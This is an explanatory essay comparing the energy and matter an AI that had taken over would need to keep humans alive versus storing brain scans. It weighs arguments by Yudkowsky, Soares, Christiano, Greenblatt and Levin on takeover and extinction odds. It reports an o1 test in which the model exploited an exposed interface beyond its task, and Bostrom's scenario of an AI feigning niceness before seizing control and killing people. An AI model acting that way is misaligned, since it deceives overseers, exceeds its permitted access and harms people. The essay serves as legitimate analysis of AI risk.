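# The resource cost of keeping humans alive compared with storing their information

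## The question and the quantities it turns on

Some researchers expect that an artificial intelligence may take control of the world and then expand its industry across Earth and the solar system. They worry most about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers and humanity would want it to have. Such an AI would have its own uses for the sunlight, land and metal on which people depend. Whether it would keep anyone alive depends partly on its aims and partly on how many resources that would take. Some writers argue that it would find living people a burden, while recordings of their brains would take almost no resources to keep. Others answer that living people also need so few resources that an AI with even the slightest concern for them would keep them alive. Both arguments depend on quantities of energy, matter and time, and a reader can work out several of these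 with school arithmetic.

### Four options

Writers usually compare four options, listed here from the most resource-intensive to the least and illustrated with a maize farmer in Kenya. With an *intact Earth*, the AI leaves the planet, its sunlight and its biosphere fit for people and builds elsewhere, and the farmer goes on planting as before. In a *habitat*, an enclosed place that keeps people alive without the natural biosphere, the farmer lives underground or in orbit while machines supply air, water and food, and industry covers the old fields. An *emulation* is a running computer model of a particular person's brain. The farmer's body is gone, but the model responds and remembers as the farmer did, perhaps in simulated fields. A *record* is stored data about the farmer's brain that no computer is running.

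*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks the first three in this order of resource use. A record must take fewer resources than an emulation, because an emulation needs the same kind of stored data plus a computer and power. It is less certain that an emulation takes fewer resources than a habitat. That is true only if computers can do the work of a brain with fewer resources than a body and its life support consume.

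The debate assumes that a *takeover* has already happened, meaning that misaligned AI has gained effectively all power over what happens on Earth. Whether a record preserves the person is a separate question, and the answer doesn't change the resources needed to store the record.

### Units

The numbers in this subject run from billions of billions down to tiny fractions, so writers use powers of ten. A thousand is 10³, a 1 followed by three zeros, and a thousandth is 10⁻³, or one divided by 10³. A billion is 10⁹ and a billionth is 10⁻⁹. Multiplying powers of ten means adding the small raised numbers, and dividing means subtracting them, so 10¹⁷ divided by 10²⁶ is 10⁻⁹. Very small fractions are easy to confuse, even though 10⁻¹⁰, for example, is 100,000 times as large as 10⁻¹⁵.

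Energy is measured in joules. Lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts (W), and one watt is one joule per second. An old-fashioned 100 W light bulb turns 100 joules of electricity into light and heat every second. The difference matters here because the options use energy on different schedules. A living body needs power continuously, and at 100 W it uses about 2.5 × 10¹¹ joules in eighty years. Making a record takes energy once, and afterwards the record needs only the power its storage medium draws, which for some media is none.

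Information is measured in bits. A bit distinguishes between two possibilities, such as 0 and 1. Eight bits make a byte, about enough to store one letter of English text. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, the capacity of a thousand one-terabyte laptop drives, and is a convenient unit for detailed scans of brain tissue.

### The Sun, Earth and the human body

The Sun emits 3.828 × 10²⁶ W, and at Earth's distance 1,361 W of sunlight falls on each square metre that directly faces the Sun. The general assembly of the International Astronomical Union adopted these standard values by resolution (IAU, 2015).

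Earth blocks as much of this light as a flat disc of the same radius would. Its equatorial radius is 6.378 × 10⁶ metres, so the disc's area is 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Multiplying that area by 1,361 W per square metre gives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. This is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. Nearly all the rest misses every planet and leaves the solar system.

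Astronomers know the Sun's output to better than 0.1 per cent, and the participants in the debate agree on the share of it that reaches Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts this share at 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. He took the figure from OpenAI's o1 model and checked only its rough size, but the astronomers' values confirm all three digits. He uses it as the share of solar energy that an AI would lose by leaving a gap for Earth in a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture much or all of its light.

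A human body runs on far less. *The Human Machine* (2016), a set of physics lecture notes from UC San Diego, converts a diet of 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories a day to 100 to 150 W, of which the brain uses about 20 W. The world average is near the bottom of that range because it includes children and people with small bodies. *Estimates of energy intake, requirements and imbalances based on anthropometric measurements* (Springmann, 2025) combines worldwide data on weight, height and physical activity with equations from studies that measured people's energy use directly. It puts the average need in 2020 at 2,158 kilocalories per person per day, or a little over 104 W (a kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds). Its averages for particular groups convert to about 58 W for children, 122 W for young adults, 96 W for people in low-income countries and 114 W for people in high-income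 ones. The round figure of 100 W that Yudkowsky and others use is therefore sound for humanity as a whole.

JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a bulletin from a Japanese agricultural research centre, puts world population at about 8.3 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. At 100 W each, 8.3 billion bodies use 8.3 × 10¹¹ W, which is about 5 millionths of the sunlight that Earth intercepts and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The sunlight that reaches Earth in two and a half minutes carries as much energy as all human bodies use in a year, and the Sun emits that much in about 70 billionths of a second.

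These 100 W cover only the energy in the food that people eat. Crops need much more light energy than the harvest contains, and a habitat must also supply air, water and a bearable temperature. A habitat would therefore need more power than the total of 8.3 × 10¹¹ W to keep people alive.

Preserving Earth may take far more energy than keeping everyone alive in a habitat. Earth intercepts about 200,000 times as much sunlight as human bodies use, which is the minimum a habitat would have to supply. If a habitat needed a hundred times that minimum, an intact Earth would still take some 2,000 times as much sunlight as the habitat. An AI might therefore be willing to maintain a habitat but not to preserve Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter.

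### Shares of what?

The *fractional cost* of an option is the share of all the resources an AI has or will have that it would give up by choosing that option. This share can change as the total changes, even if the option stays the same. Just after a takeover, an AI with no industry beyond Earth owns little else, so leaving the planet intact would mean giving up most of the resources within its reach. Once its collectors surround the Sun, the sunlight that reaches Earth is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy supply. If it later controlled a billion stars like the Sun, the share would fall to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

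A ratio between two options also differs from a share of the whole. Suppose that a record needs a millionth of the power of a living body. Replacing every living body with a record would then cut power use by a factor of a million, but on the metabolic figures alone it would save only 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. An AI that cared only about how much power it had would still take the saving, but one with even a faint preference for living people might judge it too small to bother with.

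Earth holds a much larger share of the solar system's solid material than of its sunlight, so counting matter instead of energy changes the comparison. A University of Rochester table of planetary data gives Earth's mass as 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms and the eight planets' combined mass as about 2.67 × 10²⁷ kilograms, over nine tenths of it in Jupiter and Saturn. The four rocky inner planets, Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, total only 1.18 × 10²⁵ kilograms, and Earth is half of that. *Sun*, a page of the online physics reference HyperPhysics, gives the Sun's mass as 332,800 Earths, over 99.8 per cent of the mass of the known solar system.

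| What Earth is measured against | Earth's share | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's light | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one part in 2.2 billion |
| The mass of the Sun and planets | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | one part in 333,000 |
| The mass of the eight planets | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | about 0.2 per cent |
| The mass of the four rocky planets | 0.5 | about half |

Earth's share grows by a factor of about a billion from the top row to the bottom. Which row matters depends on what the AI is short of. Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, so an AI that wanted rock and metal it could dig up for machines would look first to the inner planets. Leaving Earth intact would mean giving up half of the best material. An AI that could extract matter from the Sun would have far less reason to care about that loss. The argument that an AI would lose little by sparing Earth, because the Sun is so large, is about energy and needs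 further support before it applies to matter.

The matter in human bodies is negligible on any of these measures. At 60 kilograms each, all living people together weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of Earth's mass. A habitat's walls, soil, water and machinery would weigh more than its inhabitants, but even at ten thousand times the inhabitants' weight, they would amount to less than a billionth of Earth's mass. The difference in matter between an intact Earth and the other three options is therefore much larger than the differences among those three.

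An option can also delay an AI's expansion into space. The AI's industry would begin on Earth, where its computers and factories already are. If it had to build around people, or move them into shelters before covering the land, it would reach the rest of the solar system later. The *cost of delay* is what the AI permanently loses by expanding later or more slowly. In the simplest case, an AI that expects to collect resources at a steady rate for a billion years, but starts one year late, loses a billionth of the total.

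Greenblatt thinks the main drawback of keeping people physically alive is probably delay. He guesses that it would slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would reduce the resources that AIs would eventually control by well under a billionth. For keeping people only as emulations, he suggests a reduction closer to a trillionth. He calls these notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he doesn't derive the figures, so they deserve much less confidence than the solar ones.

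Greenblatt also estimates that preserving Earth would probably lose AIs less than a billionth of everything they would reach in the long run, and he is thinking mainly of the loss from a late start. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is similar in size but measures something different, the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth.

Delay is a small loss only for a patient AI. Greenblatt allows that an AI might be impatient enough to lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. Even if the loss were only a millionth, the delay would matter over 2,000 times as much as losing Earth's share of the sunlight.

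## The view that an indifferent AI would spare nothing, however small the cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that an AI with no interest in people would take Earth's sunlight and living matter even if it gained very little. They assume only that sparing Earth would mean giving up some resources, however few, and that the AI would have no reason to do so.

### The billionaire comparison

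Yudkowsky's 2024 essay argues against a claim common among effective accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible. They claim that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large that they will have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky responds with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault could send a stranger that amount without noticing the loss, but he doesn't because he has no reason to. Similarly, an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have slightly less energy for its other goals if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, and it would have a reason to leave one only if it valued something on Earth.

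Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and Yudkowsky points out that there are far more possible things than that.

When the essay appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, readers objected to the example because Arnault does give to charity. One commenter put the total at about $100 million, over a million times the sum in question. Another recalled that an earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and addressed this point. In that version, Gates gives away a great deal to causes he has chosen, but he still won't send the money to you.

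Another commenter thought the comparison left out that people already have their sunlight. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it up until it made $170 billion a year. If you then asked him for a pension of $77 a year so that you didn't starve, most people would expect him to agree. But he would presumably agree out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, and Yudkowsky is writing about an AI that has neither. The commenter granted that the pension case might not apply to superintelligences.

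The comparison therefore refutes one inference, from "the solar system is large" to "Earth will be left alone". It gives no evidence about whether an AI would care about people, which Yudkowsky leaves to a separate and longer argument. He also concedes that such care would take little power, since 800 GW (8 × 10¹¹ W) would keep everyone's body running "if Something wanted to do that to us". On the scale of Arnault's fortune, 800 GW corresponds to about a thirtieth of a cent, and a habitat that used a thousand times as much power would correspond to about 36 cents.

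Yudkowsky uses this concession against his opponents, arguing that having more sunlight to spare would not give an AI a motive to keep people alive if it didn't already want to. An AI that did want to wouldn't need a large solar system, because the sunlight reaching Earth could supply 800 GW many times over.

### Why an AI would want all the sunlight

An AI content with a few gigawatts would not need the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument assumes AIs will want more, and he gives several reasons. One is commercial, because if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also notes that some people stop working after their first million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. Earth would keep its sunlight only if every superintelligence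 were easily satisfied.

He also thinks training on hard problems makes AIs tenacious. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into some software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start the software with a command that printed the string.

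The third reason concerns the form of an AI's goals. Suppose training leaves an AI with a hundred wants, and it can satisfy ninety-nine of them completely. If it can always satisfy the last one a little better by using more energy, it has a reason to enclose the whole Sun. Even a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get what it wants is to build a successor that isn't lazy.

The o1 model's relentlessness is weak evidence that an AI would want energy without limit, because its task had a definite end. The argument that an AI would have a hundred wants is stronger, because only one of them has to be unlimited, but it is still a conjecture about what training produces.

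### Harvesting both

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) answers a similar objection, that Earth holds so little of the universe's energy that an AI might as well leave it alone and mine asteroids. Soares replies that an AI could kill everyone just by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors, because the biosphere would freeze. He adds that the AI wouldn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because it could harvest both. He compares it to a miner who has found a rich seam of gold but will still pick up a nugget at the tunnel entrance if it is worth the effort of bending down. For Soares, the test is whether the biosphere yields more energy than the AI must spend to get it.

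Soares applies the same reasoning to domestic animals. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and the rest are kept because some people enjoy having them around. Cows survive in large numbers partly because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful than a cow. An AI that could rearrange matter well enough would have no such reason to keep people. He also argues that people might build a rival AI, which would be a reason to kill them even if their matter were worthless.

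Forests would almost certainly pass his test. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) recounts how people burned wood for heat and to smelt metal long before they turned to fossil fuels, and they gained energy by doing so. Other life is much harder to collect. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that about 15 per cent of living matter lies deep underground or beneath the seabed, mostly as microbes. An AI might well spend more energy digging up these microbes than it would get from them.

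The test also leaves out other uses for the AI's machines. A commenter under Soares's post pointed out that an AI would have a limited number of machines at a time and might gain more by sending them to Mercury than by clearing the last life from Antarctica. Another replied that a capable AI would build more machines. If so, a shortage would only delay the harvest.

### How much energy living things contain

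Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. He warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years, but the figure is easy to check against published estimates.

Bar-On and colleagues combined hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of life on Earth. They measured it in carbon, because water content varies so much between organisms, and got a total of about 550 billion tonnes. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes of that and humans for 0.06 billion. Schramski and colleagues use the same total and estimate that living matter holds about 35 billion joules of chemical energy per tonne of carbon. Multiplying the two gives 1.9 × 10²² joules. A database of biological measurements gives a higher figure for carbohydrates, 39.9 billion joules per tonne of carbon (BioNumbers' *Global net primary productivity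 in terms of energy units*), which would raise the total to 2.2 × 10²² joules.

Earth intercepts about 1.5 × 10²² joules of sunlight a day. The chemical energy in all living things equals about 31 hours of that sunlight on the lower conversion and 35 hours on the higher one. The census total could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, so the full range is 18 hours to two and a half days. The whole Sun emits the same amount of energy in about 50 millionths of a second.

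Soares's figure looks more accurate for land. The census puts about 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land, which covers 29 per cent of Earth's surface. This is roughly 110 million joules per square metre. The atmosphere reflects or absorbs about half of the incoming sunlight, and BioNumbers gives an average of 160 W per square metre at the ground, counting nights and clouds, or 14 million joules a day. An average square metre of land therefore holds about eight days' sunlight, close to the ten that Soares remembered. The amount is higher in forests and far lower in deserts. Life in the sea holds only about an hour's sunlight per square metre. The average for the whole globe, including life deep underground, is a little under three days.

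Real machines would lose energy whether the AI collected sunlight or burned plants. A solar panel turns about 20 per cent of the light into electricity, and a power station that burned wood might turn a third of the heat into electricity. At those rates, a panel would need about two weeks to produce as much electricity as burning the plants it replaced. It would then go on producing, whereas the AI could burn the plants only once.

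Regrowing the plants and harvesting them again would yield very little energy. Schramski and colleagues put new plant growth at about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year, which is the energy Earth receives from the Sun in a little over three hours. According to Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, photosynthesis uses only about 0.5 per cent of the sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface. An AI that wanted energy would gain far more by using the land under a forest to collect sunlight than by harvesting the trees.

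Human bodies would supply an indifferent AI with almost no energy. Soares quotes an old line of Yudkowsky's about such an AI: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." At 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, all human bodies together hold about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, which equals the sunlight Earth receives in 12 seconds, or roughly the energy those bodies use in a month.

### A positive but tiny gain

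The value of the biosphere's energy to an AI depends on how much energy the AI already has. Schramski and colleagues estimated humanity's total energy use in 2013 at 1.68 × 10¹³ W. An AI that had just taken over human industry would start with roughly that much.

| The AI's energy supply | Power | Time to match all the energy in living things |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2013 | 1.7 × 10¹³ W | 36 years |
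| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 31 hours |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 50 millionths of a second |

In the top row, the biosphere is a substantial source of energy. Schramski and colleagues estimate that recoverable fossil fuels hold up to 4 × 10²² joules, about twice as much, though Soares could reply that the AI would burn those too. The biosphere's energy would also quickly matter less as the AI's industry grew. An AI that started from the 2013 level and doubled its supply every year would take less than five years to produce as much energy as the whole biosphere contains.

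Even a brief head start matters in Soares's argument because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that launches its probes earlier can get to some that a later one would miss. Extra energy early on might let it finish its designs or its probes sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted in a reply to the post that burning the biosphere could speed an AI up slightly, but he called the effect a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable. The table's figures support his view for any AI that already collects most of Earth's sunlight, because the biosphere could then save it little more than a day, but they support it less for an AI that still runs on power stations built by people.

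If Arnault's $170 billion fortune represents one year of the Sun's output, the sunlight that falls on Earth is worth $77 every year, while all the energy in living things is worth about 27 cents and can be collected only once. Harvesting both would leave the AI with more energy in the long run, as Soares maintains, but the gain is small compared with the Sun's output, and nearly all of it comes from the sunlight.

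### The dependence on complete indifference

Suppose an AI would give up at most some fraction of its resources to keep people alive on an intact Earth. It spares them if that fraction is larger than the fraction it would lose by doing so. A completely indifferent AI would give up nothing, so any cost above zero is too much, whether it is $77 or 27 cents. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources would accept losing more than twice as much as Earth's sunlight, although delay or going without Earth's matter could still lose it more than a billionth. The conclusion can therefore reverse when the AI's concern for people rises from zero to one part in a billion.

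Soares accepts that his argument covers only an indifferent AI. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that it "alone is not enough" to show that AI would probably kill everyone, and that a key further step is the claim that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He and Yudkowsky still held that view when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, they write that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they allow that AIs might end up with preferences that slightly resemble human ones, but expect most such preferences to do nothing for the people who are actually alive.

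## The view that living people are cheap enough for slight concern to save them

Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, accept much of what Soares says about an indifferent AI. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power, didn't care about people and had no outside reason to keep them alive. But the three doubt that AIs would be completely indifferent. They also think keeping people alive would take such a small share of an AI's resources that very slight concern could be enough.

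### What an AI would gain by killing people

Christiano made the case in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's total resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of the gain would come from speed, because an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, or by hours or days in the faster scenario he associates with MIRI. He also thought a climate ruined by rapid industry was a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson swarm that blocked the Sun.

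Christiano gave no calculation for the range. Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, falls inside it, but this is partly a coincidence because he was thinking mainly about delay. The range is also wide enough that an AI willing to give up a hundred-billionth of its resources would spare people if the share required were at the low end and kill them if it were at the high end.

Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year and a billionth at about $100,000. He argued that most people and societies would spend much more than a trillionth on aims such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In Yudkowsky's example, Arnault has no reason to send a stranger $77, but Christiano thinks minds like ours have reasons to give up such a small share of their resources for many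 things. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care at all. He could see the chance of slight concern being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

The comparison works better for humanity than for a single mind. Among eight billion people with different tastes, someone will pay for almost anything, but AIs with the same training might all fail to care about the same things. Greenblatt also points out that people and organisations almost never carry out small priorities well when these need few resources but are unrelated to their other work, because of the trouble involved. He thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might manage it better.

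Christiano also notes that if an AI gains so little by killing people, even a faint wish to see them dead would outweigh the resources at stake. His estimate therefore shifts the question from resources to the AI's preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences would be kind.

Shulman replied that he agreed with almost all of Christiano's comment. He added that an AI might keep people alive for reasons other than affection, such as their value for science or trade, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. He thought that even several AI guards for each person would take few resources. He also objected to warnings of near-certain death on grounds of honesty. He argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so a false warning would mislead them. He compared such warnings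 to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

### Greenblatt's ranking of costs

Greenblatt guesses that keeping Earth intact would take under a billionth of the available resources, shelters less, and emulations about a trillionth. These guesses fit Christiano's range. He later explained in the Redwood Research discussion how the delay could be so short. The AIs could build at full speed until they had enough industry to make shelters, then pause only while they moved people in. Sparing Earth would delay them longer, probably by less than a year and at most by about three. Looking after people later would take almost nothing by comparison. Even a whole star for humanity, handed over after a few decades, would be far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources in all the galaxies.

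In the same discussion, Greenblatt judged that emulating everyone would cause a delay comparable to that of moving them into shelters, because an AI would have to gather people and scan them before they died. If so, keeping bodies alive and emulating people could differ much less in total resources given up than the gap between a billionth and a trillionth suggests. An AI that preferred living bodies even slightly would then give up little extra by keeping them.

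An AI with slight concern for people might still leave them in a ruined world. Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans while people live in a shelter, and adds that it might instead scan their brains and emulate them, especially if they would consent. His figures for deaths depend on how he counts such cases. He counts emulated people as alive if they accept emulation or would accept it after reflection, and as dead if they would still object. He also counts as dead anyone the AI alters into someone very different. *Extinction*, in his usage, means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years.

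### From small costs to 50 per cent deaths

Greenblatt's notes list three ways people could die. AIs might kill them to win or keep power. Industrial expansion might destroy what people need to live. Or AIs might actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. The argument about the resources needed to keep people alive applies mainly to industrial expansion, which Greenblatt covers in the most detail.

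He puts the chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. The AIs might prefer this themselves, or others might reward them for it. Those others could be aliens that the AIs meet later, or distant beings with whom they trade without contact, each side acting on its prediction of the other (*acausal trade*). When asked in the discussion how much of his estimate rested on each motive, he suggested 60 per cent on trade and 40 per cent on the AIs' own preferences.

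He then estimates a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Multiplying the 0.85 chance that people have this protection by the 0.8 chance that it works gives 0.68, or roughly 70 per cent. He also estimates a 30 per cent chance that AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for people, which lowers the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 per cent and raises the combined chance to 72 per cent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

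| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | about 25% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| All causes, given a takeover | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

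If the three chances of extinction are independent, they combine to 22 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50 per cent. This is an average over possible outcomes, so an even chance of everyone living or everyone dying would give the same figure.

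All of these inputs are judgements, and Greenblatt has changed his mind about similar ones several times. In comments on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He lowered this to about a third later in the thread, and to perhaps 20 per cent in a later edit. After publishing the 2025 notes he became more pessimistic again, and in the Redwood Research discussion he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25 to about 35 per cent, partly because he was unsure what should count as extinction.

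The 85 per cent chance of slight concern affects the result more than the exact amount of resources needed. One commenter under the Redwood Research notes found the basic argument reasonable, but couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 per cent. With Greenblatt's 20 per cent allowance for failure, that gives an 8 to 12 per cent chance that slight concern protects people from industrial expansion, compared with his 70 per cent. Two people can therefore agree that keeping humans alive would take a billionth of available resources and still disagree about whether nearly everyone would die.

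A takeover would be dangerous even if industrial expansion killed nobody. Greenblatt's other figures would still imply about a 9 per cent chance of extinction and, on average, the deaths of more than a quarter of people.

### Where slight concern would fail

Christiano and Greenblatt both expect that a takeover could kill billions of people. Christiano put the chance at around 50 per cent, and said he would find even 10 per cent unacceptable. Greenblatt adds that the survivors would have lost control of their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could ensure humanity's survival with a trivial amount of resources, but only if it cared enough to spare them.

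One of Greenblatt's exceptions is an AI so impatient that even a month's delay would be a serious loss. He thinks such an AI would be less likely to take over, because much of what it wanted might have lost its value by the time it succeeded. It would also be more willing to accept a deal with people.

Christiano worries most about competition between AIs. A few days' head start would gain AIs as a group almost nothing, but it could let one AI take a much larger share of resources from its rivals. That AI might seize resources people needed even if it would rather have spared those people. Greenblatt agrees that slight concern could fail to save people in an industrial race if the AIs couldn't coordinate and any AI that protected people would lose a substantial share. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead. On this point,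 his view is more favorable than Christiano's to the argument that people need few enough resources for slight concern to save them.

An AI might also kill people during the takeover, while it is still weak, either to carry out threats or because it can't otherwise make itself safe from them. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could reduce the danger from humanity to almost nothing using much less than a trillionth of its resources, so Soares's worry about people building a rival would matter mainly early on. Greenblatt expects a small motive to spare people to do little to prevent these early deaths, though a large one might.

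Greenblatt was moderately persuaded that the number of deaths in an AI takeover might be limited, because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters in the Redwood Research discussion replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI wouldn't need one. Greenblatt answered that some regimes live off minerals and need few citizens, and that avoiding bloodshed is often still the best strategy. Another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, which Greenblatt guessed would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Coups are useful evidence that seizing power needn't require mass killing, but they are weak evidence about an attacker that doesn't depend on people for labour, food or recognition.

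AIs might also fail to act on a concern they have, by mistake or because they never get around to something so minor. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely.

One commenter pointed out that an AI that cared as much about whales or chimpanzees as about humans would need far more resources to protect them all, because it would have to preserve ecosystems or build substitutes for them as well as shelter people. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about human preferences, but accepted the point.

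### Levin's objection

In 2026 the researcher John Clark Levin argued that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which an AI kills a large part of humanity and leaves the rest alive. Levin expects either few deaths or almost total extinction. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without an AI takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

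Levin argues that people wouldn't wait for industry to kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while others lived, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing, perhaps with extra effort, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards. He also expects defences to hold up fairly well until they collapse, as hospitals do in a pandemic. He compares the rarity of intermediate outcomes to air travel, where most accidents kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

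Most of this concerns conflict and doesn't change the estimate of the resources needed to keep people alive. An AI that already had effectively all power could move people into shelters before it damaged the oceans, and they would have little chance of stopping it. Levin's argument is stronger against the cases in which Greenblatt expects many deaths but not extinction. It is also a reason to doubt that an AI would ever calmly compare the resources each option requires, because it might kill people earlier, while they could still resist. Levin adds that rogue AIs may be irrational, as current models sometimes are when they defy people, and an irrational AI might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests.

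His 89 per cent figure is harder to use against the cost argument. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number follows if takeovers are exactly the 37 per cent of futures in which more than 1 per cent of people die, and about half of humanity dies in the intermediate cases: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 0.89. On that reading, no takeover spares more than 99 per cent of people. But slight concern would spare that many if it worked, so using the figure against the cost argument would mean assuming from the start that the argument fails.

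## The view that people would be kept as stored records

Christiano and Greenblatt argue that an AI with slight concern for people might keep them alive. Other writers imagine an AI that, instead of keeping people alive, scans their brains, stores the data and uses their land for something else.

Discussions of this outcome often treat three separate claims as one: that records take fewer resources than living people, that an AI is more likely to keep records than to keep people alive, and that an AI that kept the records would have saved the people. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

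### Moravec's tapes and Bostrom's scans

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early account of storing people as data, a prospect he looked forward to. In *After Life* (1989), he imagined a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. For each layer, the surgeon writes a program that behaves as the tissue does, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, and then removes the tissue. At the end, the whole mind runs on a computer. Moravec pointed out that the patient could then copy the program to some future equivalent of magnetic tape. If an accident destroyed the computer, another could load the tape, and the patient would lose only the experiences since the last copy.

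Moravec also wanted to collect information from other species. Dolphins, elephants and whales would contribute their thoughts and skills, while the simplest organisms would contribute little more than their DNA. He thought this knowledge might be safer in databanks spreading through the universe. He also considered protein a poor material for space, because it is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures and is easily damaged by radiation. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he predicted that robots would take over space and, as empty territory ran out, would compete by putting matter to ever more refined uses.

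But the people Moravec describes choose to become data and go on living as running programs, with the tape only as a backup. He describes the technique and the databanks, but not an AI that stores people because it has little other use for them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to that in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group, outlines his takeover scenario, in which an AI learns to improve itself, plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts openly. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Bostrom writes that the AI could then cover Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers, perhaps within days or weeks, and people would die because they had lost their habitat. He adds that if human brains contained information relevant to the AI's goals, it could take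 them apart, scan them and move the data to a "more efficient and secure storage format".

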